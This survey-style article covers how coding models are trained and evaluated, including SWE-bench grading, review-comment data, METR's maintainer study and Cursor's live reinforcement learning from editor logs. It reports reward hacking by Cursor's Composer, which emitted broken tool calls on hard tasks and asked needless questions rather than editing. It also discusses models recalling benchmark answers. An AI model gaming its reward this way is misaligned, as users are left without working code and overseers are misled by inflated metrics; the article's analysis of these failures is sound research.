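OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a model's patch is graded. One set of tests fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed properly. A second set passes both before and after the fix, to check that the patch breaks nothing else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets, and the model can't see any of them.

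Some of the original problems were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests were too specific. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

Agents now write many of the tests in pull requests, which could make future benchmarks of this kind harder to build. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests added with merged performance fixes also passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases. This is partly because slow code still gives the right results, but such tests can't be used to check whether a patch fixed the problem. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks or none. A test without an explicit check can still catch a crash, but not a wrong answer.

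### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

Running an old project's tests requires recreating the software it depended on, which is a lot of work for thousands of projects. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by comparing patches as text. The team, based mainly at Meta, found 24 million merged pull requests in GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024. About 11 million remained after it removed requests made by bots, empty or enormous changes, and changes that only updated version numbers. For training, it selected requests that fixed a bug described in a linked issue.

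The collected data included review comments and every intermediate commit, but the reward depended only on the final patch, so the model never learned what reviewers had objected to.

The model received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, including some that needed no change. (In earlier experiments the team had shown only the files that people had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw.) A badly formatted answer earned −1. Any other answer earned its similarity to the merged patch, as calculated by a standard Python function:

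> similarity = 2M / T

Here T is the total number of characters in the two patches, and M is the number of characters in the passages that match. Suppose the merged patch contains the line `if count >= limit:`. Two other versions of that line would score as follows:

| Line | Same behavior as the merged line? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if count > limit:` | No, it fails when the two numbers are equal | 0.97 |
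| `if limit <= count:` | Yes | 0.50 |

In a longer patch the two scores would be closer, but the faulty version would still score higher. The training method generates 16 answers to each issue and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it would favor the bug over the correct alternative. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that work equally well but are written differently.

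The reward is still useful because a patch that resembles the merged one at least changes the right part of the right file. When the team rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the model learned less.

The trained model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. It wrote 500 patches for each problem, and the system used automatically generated tests to help choose one. A simpler comparison gave each model the files that needed fixing and a single attempt:

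| Model | Correct format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original Llama came from learning the format. About 44% of Llama's correctly formatted answers solved the problem, compared with 36% of the trained model's, although Llama probably managed the format mostly on easier problems. The five-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is better evidence that the model learned to repair code from the reward, but some of that lead could reflect a difference in training data, because the supervised model also trained on general coding and dialog data.

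Later research found similar limits. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a reward based on matching text reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5. Asking a language model how close the generated patch was in meaning to the reference patch worked better, presumably because it could recognize a correct fix that was written differently.

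Where the tests can be run, they can supply the reward directly. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) uses

> reward = λ₁A + λ₂F + λ₃P

A is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. F is the share of originally failing tests that now pass, P is the share of originally passing tests that still pass, and the λs are fixed weights. This reward gives both correct versions of the line above the same score. But a patch that changes nothing still gets all of λ₃, and a model can also raise its reward by exploiting gaps in the tests. That would be reward hacking, where a model scores well on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

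### Review comments and their noise

Unlike most revision histories, code review often records the reason for a change, because reviewers write their objections next to the code. A model can learn from this both to write the comment from the code and to revise the code from the comment.

The standard collection is CodeReviewer (2022), which covers nine programming languages and more than 1,000 projects. Its training set for writing comments has 117,739 pairs of a code change and a comment. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) used 176,613 samples from CodeReviewer, 61% of them in Python, Go or Java.

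Many of the comments are poor training examples. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) checked 270 from the training set and judged 172 (64%) valid, meaning they clearly asked for an improvement to the code. One valid comment showed the contributor a shorter way to create a list. A typical "noisy" comment was "Why do we have this flag?" A model trained on such comments will learn to ask questions when it should point out problems, even though the reviewer may have had a good reason to ask and the contributor may have removed the flag afterwards.

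*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger share of unsuitable pairs in the same collection, 184 out of 383 (48%). In 98 of them the comment asked for no change, and in 25 its meaning was unclear. The other 61 depended on something outside the code shown, such as another part of the file. If those 61 are counted as suitable, the unsuitable share falls to 32%, close to Liu and colleagues' 36%. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about whether a good comment belongs in the training data when the model can't see what it refers to.

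Neither team's definition of a valid comment requires checking that the reviewer was right, so a confident, specific request for a harmful change could qualify. The revision that followed doesn't prove the reviewer was right either, since contributors may give in to a mistaken reviewer to get their code merged. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) uses a reviewer's past work as a sign of how good their comments are, which might reduce the influence of such mistakes but can't identify them.

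### Filtering and rewriting comments

Filtering seems to help even when it removes most of the data. Liu and colleagues used language models to sort the review comments and trained only on those classed as valid. The training set shrank by 25% to 66%, but the resulting models scored 7.5% to 13% higher on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written one. BLEU alone would be weak evidence, because a good comment scores badly if it raises a different problem from the one the human reviewer raised. By the team's own ratings, though, the generated comments also became up to 24% more informative and up to 11% more relevant.

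The filters were only moderately accurate. When Centellas-Claros and colleagues tested several on their 383 pairs, one of the better ones kept 167, 71% of them suitable, compared with 52% of the whole sample. It also discarded 40% of the suitable pairs. These filters used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so current models would probably do better. But even a better filter can't supply the missing parts of the file, and the model needs to see more of the project to handle comments that depend on them.

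Developers can also rewrite poor comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) used a language model to make comments clearer, shorter and more polite, and training on the rewritten comments improved both generated comments and code revisions. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who continued this work, found that the rewritten comments all sounded alike. Their new version leaves good comments alone and uses them as examples for rewriting the bad ones, which restored some variety. Both methods aim to preserve each comment's content, so a wrong comment would remain wrong and become more persuasive.

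Past comments also serve as tests for AI reviewers. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight leading models reviewed 350 pull requests. When the models saw only the changes, they found 15% to 31% of the problems that people had raised. Some human comments must have been impossible to anticipate from the changes alone. In Centellas-Claros and colleagues' sample, that was true of 61 (23%) of the 260 comments that were either suitable or would have been with more context. So missing context explains part of the low scores but probably not most of them.

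A test based only on past comments also gives a model no credit for finding a real bug that the reviewers overlooked. GitHub's benchmark, *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), takes its correct answers from several sources, which should reduce this problem. Newer histories contain many AI-written reviews, as GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* shows, and developers need to remove these before using the histories for training or testing.

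### Would maintainers merge patches that pass the tests?

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes all of their project's tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool.

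The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. In the main analysis, they reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's automated grader, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

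The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the results for AI:

> adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, half the rate for human patches, the model's adjusted score would be 50%. Scores from the automated grader need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the grader.

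On average, the maintainer score was 24 percentage points below the automated grader's with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the human baseline.

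METR's margin of error of about five points understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because it does not include the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

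The 68% figure means that maintainers would have asked for more changes to about a third of the human patches their projects had once merged. Standards may have risen since, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. But many of these rejections seem to have been about details, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the AI models' success rate was still about half their rate on the tests, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

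### Why the maintainers said no

For each rejection, the maintainers chose one of three main reasons: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Quality problems included long-winded code and disregard for the project's conventions. Such problems are to be expected, because the tests don't measure code quality. The rejections for not solving the problem are more damaging to the benchmark, because those patches had passed its tests for correctness.

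The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models.

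METR warns against taking the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their pull requests after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and three projects, and the gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

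The evidence on progress over time is much weaker. Maintainer scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely statistically significant and shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. The data cover five models from two companies, which is too few to support the blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, which concluded from the same data that models' programming had not improved for over a year.

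### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with later ones. The patches also came from runs that the research group Epoch AI did before upgrading its testing setup in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the upgrade improved scores significantly. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes progress as fast and increasingly hard to measure. The 24-point gap therefore applies to 2024 and 2025 models, and today's gap could be quite different.

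The closest follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write down in advance what would make them refuse a patch. They spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks from 36 projects. Tests check some requirements, and a language model judges others, such as readability. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

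One task asked for a new function that prints warnings, and the maintainer had made using it everywhere in the project an essential requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

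In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be compared with METR's, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose them to be hard. The announcement also gives no score for human patches, so it leaves open a question raised by METR's result, which is how many of those patches the maintainers' own rules would reject. The scores are already out of date, because Cognition's public leaderboard has moved on to version 2.0, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes.

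FrontierCode guards against empty tests by running the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. The 17 sets of tests in *Merged, Not Measured* that passed on unfixed code would not have met this requirement.

### Why OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks

METR's maintainers found patches that the tests should have rejected. OpenAI found the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They concluded that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct patches.

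In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The merged patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before any tests run.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue hadn't asked for. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark described only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

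METR had seen little sign of this problem. For 27 issues, its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose to examine problems its model kept failing. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score by then was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of the unsolved ones, and a higher score would increasingly depend on guessing what the original developers had done.

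OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Among the flagged tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which may be too low because the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

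The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither figure is high enough to account for all the broken tasks the models passed, so they must also have passed some with unfair tests or misleading instructions, by guessing well or remembering the answer.

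OpenAI traces these faults to the tests' original purpose. A developer who adds a test to a pull request wants to confirm that this change works. The reviewers can see the code, so it doesn't matter if the test depends on a function's name. Maintainers and contributors may also have settled important details in a long discussion that the benchmark leaves out. The test was good enough for its original purpose and becomes unfair only when someone uses it to grade a different solution.

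### Models that have seen the answers

Public revision histories are also weak as tests because models may have trained on them. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified. Given a few words of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two added lines exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of an issue and its fix from the problem's ID alone.

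These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also reports that models did better on problems they had seen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might know that too, so it isn't always clear whether a model is recalling an answer or using general knowledge of the software.

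Researchers can try to keep training and test data apart. Wei and colleagues removed every SWE-bench project from their own training data, though this couldn't undo anything Llama had already learned. Donato and colleagues drew their 13,339 pull requests from projects with requests opened after 3 October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends. That protects a test of GPT-4o, but newer models may have trained on later data, so such a collection has to be renewed constantly.

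Cognition keeps its tasks private instead, which is safer but prevents outsiders from checking whether the grading is fair. The original project may still be public, and an agent with internet access can look for the solution while it works. Epoch AI reports that FrontierCode 1.1 therefore gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the answer.

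## Accept, edit and undo logs in coding assistants

Before opening a pull request, a developer may have rejected dozens of an assistant's suggestions and corrected several others. GitHub has no record of that work, but the code editor can log every step. Companies that make coding assistants already train models on these logs, which hardly anyone else can see.

### What an editor can record

Early versions of GitHub Copilot only suggested code completions, which the developer could accept or ignore by typing on. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports what Copilot logged for 2,047 developers over four weeks. The average developer saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 (27%). Copilot then checked several times whether the accepted code was still there. On average, 64% of a developer's accepted suggestions were unchanged after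 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. Counting suggestions with only small changes (an edit distance under 33%) as well, the figures were 86% and 76%, so most of the early edits were minor.

Coding agents, which make larger changes and exchange messages with the developer, provide further signals. The editor can log whether the developer undoes a change, whether the code is still in the project later, and whether the next message is a complaint. All of these events are ambiguous:

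| Logged event | Obvious reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts the code | It is right | It is wrong, but fixing it is easier than writing it |
| The developer presses Escape | It is wrong | It appeared at a bad moment |
| The developer keeps typing | It is wrong | They never looked at it |
| The developer changes accepted code | It had an error | They changed their mind about what they wanted |
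| The developer undoes a change | It was bad | They wanted to try another version |
| The code is still there later | It works | Nobody has run that part of the program yet |
| The next message is a complaint | The model failed | The fault was in older code |

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much acceptance rates overstate the share of suggestions that users keep largely intact. It covers 10,696 users of an assistant for Ansible, a language for automating the management of computer systems. Users accepted 65.9% of the assistant's suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% when the researchers excluded suggestions where users then edited at least half of the code or changed a critical part. About a quarter of the accepted suggestions therefore needed substantial repair.

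Rejections are also hard to interpret. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) distinguishes cases where the model had no good suggestion from cases where the developer didn't want one. A rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding the developer of a function's name even if the arguments are wrong. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor, separately from suggestions that the developer typed past.

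Ziegler and colleagues asked developers how productive they felt and found that the acceptance rate was the best predictor of their answers. The correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. They had expected the survival of accepted code to matter more, but the share that was unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. They suggest that a rough template can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line. The survey measured how developers felt, so it can't settle whether acceptance or survival is better at identifying correct code.

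Ziegler and colleagues also warn that a tool can raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half, without becoming more useful. Suppose users accept 27 of 100 suggestions. If the tool splits each one, shows the second half only to users who accepted the first, and they accept that too, they will have accepted 54 of 127 suggestions, or 43%. *A Transformer-Based Approach* cites research by Mozannar and colleagues, who found that optimizing for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. The main measure in *Control Models* is the share of all code written that came from completions. Splitting suggestions doesn't raise this share, but long-winded suggestions might.

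### Training a model to suggest less

The best-documented case of training on live logs is Cursor, an AI code editor. SpaceX finished buying the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

Cursor started with Tab, its completion model, which handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

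> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show nothing when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights in the direction of the average of

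> R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the user's code, y is what the model did, and R is the reward. π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y. The part after the multiplication sign is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The formula works only if the examples come from the model that Cursor is currently training. If an old version kept suggesting comments that users rejected, and the new version has stopped, training on the old logs would keep penalizing suggestions the model no longer makes. The logs would also contain no feedback on what the new version does instead. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can train the next one. For Tab, a round took one and a half to two hours.

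The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They benefited from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, but these figures are not evidence that the accepted code improved.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for agent work. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use, in rounds of about five hours:

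1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's servers convert billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the next round begins.

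The short rounds keep the data "on-policy", meaning that all or nearly all of it comes from the version of the model being trained. The reward is still noisy, and training takes large batches of data to make progress. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

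These are small improvements, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If 80 out of 100 edits had persisted before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 82. Some of the drop in complaints may be due to faster responses. The persistence rate would also rise if the model avoided difficult edits, because only the safer ones would be counted.

An A/B test at least compares versions over the same period. In the early Copilot data, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. If Cursor simply compared successive five-hour versions, a difference of that size could easily hide a small improvement or be mistaken for one.

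### Broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking by Composer. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model writes when it needs the editor to read a file or run a command. The editor can't carry out an invalid call, and Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data.

A broken call had no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0, so it was safer than attempting a task Composer was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. Attempting the task has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than 0. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

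The model could have produced this result without a plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that it acted deliberately. Training lowers the probability of ordinary failed attempts, which raises the probability of other outputs. Training never made broken calls less likely, even though they were also failures, so they could become more common without ever receiving a positive reward.

The fix was to keep the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then also earn −1, so an honest attempt would be better whenever it had any chance of success.

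### Questions in place of edits

The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward. A clarifying question contained no edit to penalize, so Composer learned to respond to risky requests with questions.

Some of these questions were welcome, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But at some point, such as when the user has explained everything, asking another question should become worse than attempting the task. Because of what the post calls a quirk in the reward function, this never happened. The share of responses with edits kept falling and would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

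Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code and changed the reward function until the rate stabilized. It hasn't published either version of the function, so outsiders can't tell whether the change removed the incentive to avoid hard edits or only offset it.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is harmless because a user who gets no completion can just type the line. But if a user asks an agent to repair a program and it responds with a needless question, the program is still broken.

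### Errors that users don't see

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and won't tolerate cheating, so each hack works like a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

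The argument depends on that "if", and the reward did not meet the condition in either of Cursor's own examples. Users who ran into broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples. In the second case, the warning came from a chart of the editing rate, which a company could also monitor in a simulation. Live use has an advantage because the logs contain evidence of users' annoyance, but somebody has to look for it.

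There is no such evidence for errors that users don't notice. According to the post, Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. An edit with a bug that corrupts a file once a month will therefore look like a success.

Training could even make such errors more common. Suppose that, out of 100 edits, 10 crash at once and 10 quietly give wrong results. Users undo the crashing edits and complain about them. If a new version of the model adds code to the 10 crashing edits that ignores the error and carries on, nothing crashes, but 20 edits give wrong results. Users keep more edits and fewer complain, just as if the model had fixed the crashes.

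The tests before each release may catch some of this if they cover it. Cursor also expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That may be true when people can check the result by running the program. But longer tasks also produce more code to read, and projects already merge many pull requests from agents within minutes.

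### An open version without the users

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the open training framework RLinf, describes how they rebuilt Cursor's method for Tab. They modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab. The plugin reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user is still considering the suggestion.

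The team didn't have enough users to train on, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in place of users to score each completion from 0 to 10. After training on 3,000 Python examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved its average score on 1,000 other examples from 4.532 to 6.897. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 6.545.

The experiment shows that the software works and that a small model can learn to score higher with a fixed judge. It gives little evidence about whether the code improved, because DeepSeek's scores served as both the reward and the test. It also leaves out what makes Cursor's method interesting, because DeepSeek, unlike a human user, never accepts a suggestion in haste or complains about it an hour later.

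### Who may train on the logs

The rules differ between assistants and sometimes between plans for the same assistant:

| Assistant | Training on users' interactions |
|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | No |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Yes |
| Zed | Only if the customer opts in |

Copilot's rules, which date from 24 April 2026, allow GitHub to collect data including outputs that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Before then, GitHub had trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. It gives no figures, and a higher acceptance rate has the weaknesses described above.

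GitHub says it doesn't train on private projects "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers. But when someone uses Copilot in a private project, GitHub can train on the code Copilot processes unless that person has opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to share this data with affiliates such as Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Opting out stops future collection but doesn't affect models already trained on the data. heise online's *Only with opt-out* adds that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt from this use of their data.

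A June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that with Privacy Mode off, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions and train on them. Its privacy policy seems stricter. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, rules out training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions unless a security review has flagged them, the user has reported them to Cursor, or the user has explicitly agreed. The two texts are consistent only if turning off Privacy Mode counts as explicit agreement. The clause was still in ConductAtlas's November 2026 entry, after the takeover.

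Who else can use the data matters more after the change of owner. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers at Cursor found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX released an AI agent in August. An investigation isn't proof that any data reached SpaceX. Constantin's *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026) reports that, in the same month, Cursor switched on a new code hosting service by default for paying customers without publishing data terms for it.

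The terms of Zed, another code editor, forbid Zed and its AI providers from training on customer data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions unless users opt out, according to Feedbagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*.

These rules also affect what the models learn. Copilot's training data now leaves out its business customers, who may have stricter standards for code than people working on personal projects.

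### What outsiders can check

Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's summary of editor logs, whereas anyone can reread a public pull request and disagree with the maintainer's decision. Ziegler and colleagues published their usage measurements and survey scores, so other researchers can recalculate the correlations but can't see whether the accepted code was correct. Sahoo and colleagues published the code for their service and analysis, which lets other teams apply the same stricter definition of acceptance to their own users. Cursor has published three percentages and some charts for Composer.

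Outside researchers can test Composer, for example by giving it the same risky requests every week and counting how often it asks a question. But if Cursor releases a new version every five hours, a test that takes a day may cover several versions, and nobody outside the company can repeat it on the old ones.

A more promising option is for researchers to collect their own logs from volunteers, using an open plugin like RLinf's. They would get far less data than Cursor does, but they could keep the code and have reviewers check the edits that nobody complained about.

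## Estimating how reliable editors are and what they miss

Reviewers who check edits make mistakes too. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Statistical methods can partly replace an answer key by comparing people's judgments with one another or with what later editors did, but all of these methods have trouble with errors that everybody overlooks.

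### Judging reviewers by their agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model for estimating patients' true answers from the answers on record. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), it became a workhorse for combining labels from many annotators. It estimates the right labels and each annotator's error rates together:

1. Take the majority's label for each item as a first guess.
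2. Work out how often each reviewer was wrong, assuming these labels are right.
3. Recalculate the labels, giving more weight to reviewers with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge whether ten machine-translated sentences are faulty. They all agree on five. Anna is the only one to disagree on one sentence, Ben on two and Carla on two. The full model has two error rates for each reviewer, one for missing faulty sentences and one for flagging good ones. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each reviewer has a single accuracy and that half the sentences are faulty.

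By majority vote, Anna is right on 90% of the sentences and the others on 80%. The odds that Anna is right about the sentence where she stands alone are then

> (0.9 / 0.1) ÷ [(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2)] = 9/16

which is a probability of 36%. The next round counts that sentence as 36% correct for Anna and 64% correct for Ben and Carla, and treats the other sentences in the same way. With the new accuracies, Anna's probability rises to 45%. It eventually settles at 72%, with an accuracy of 95% for Anna and 72% for each of the others, so the model overrules the majority. The reason is that Anna agrees with each colleague on seven sentences, while they agree with each other on only six.

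Ten sentences are far too few for real use, since one changed vote could reverse the result. Two reviewers are also too few, because their disagreements don't show which one was wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

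The model assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is known, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. This assumption fails when reviewers miss the same errors for the same reason. For example, if four of the ten sentences contain a mistranslated hospital term that only Carla knows, she flags all four, while Anna and Ben pass them. If all three judge the other six correctly, the model will estimate that Anna and Ben are always right and that Carla is right 60% of the time. In fact, Carla is always right, and Anna and Ben are right 60% of the time. Adding more reviewers who don't know the term would make the wrong estimates look more certain.

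Allowing for difficult items doesn't solve this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct judgment is

> 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here α is the reviewer's ability and β is how easy the item is. If both are positive, the reviewer's chance of being right never falls below 50%, but Anna and Ben had no chance of getting the hospital term right. A better remedy is to have someone with different knowledge check a sample.

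The method also needs several independent judgments of the same item. WMT's repeated annotations provide them, but most revision histories have one editor per change.

### Credit for text that survives

Wikipedia's revision histories show what later editors did with each contribution. Adler and de Alfaro (2007) used these records to score authors in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*. In their method, later known as WikiTrust, authors gain reputation when their work persists and lose it when others quickly undo it.

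After someone adds text, each of the next ten revisions by other people can earn the author credit. With the constants that Adler and de Alfaro chose, the gain is about

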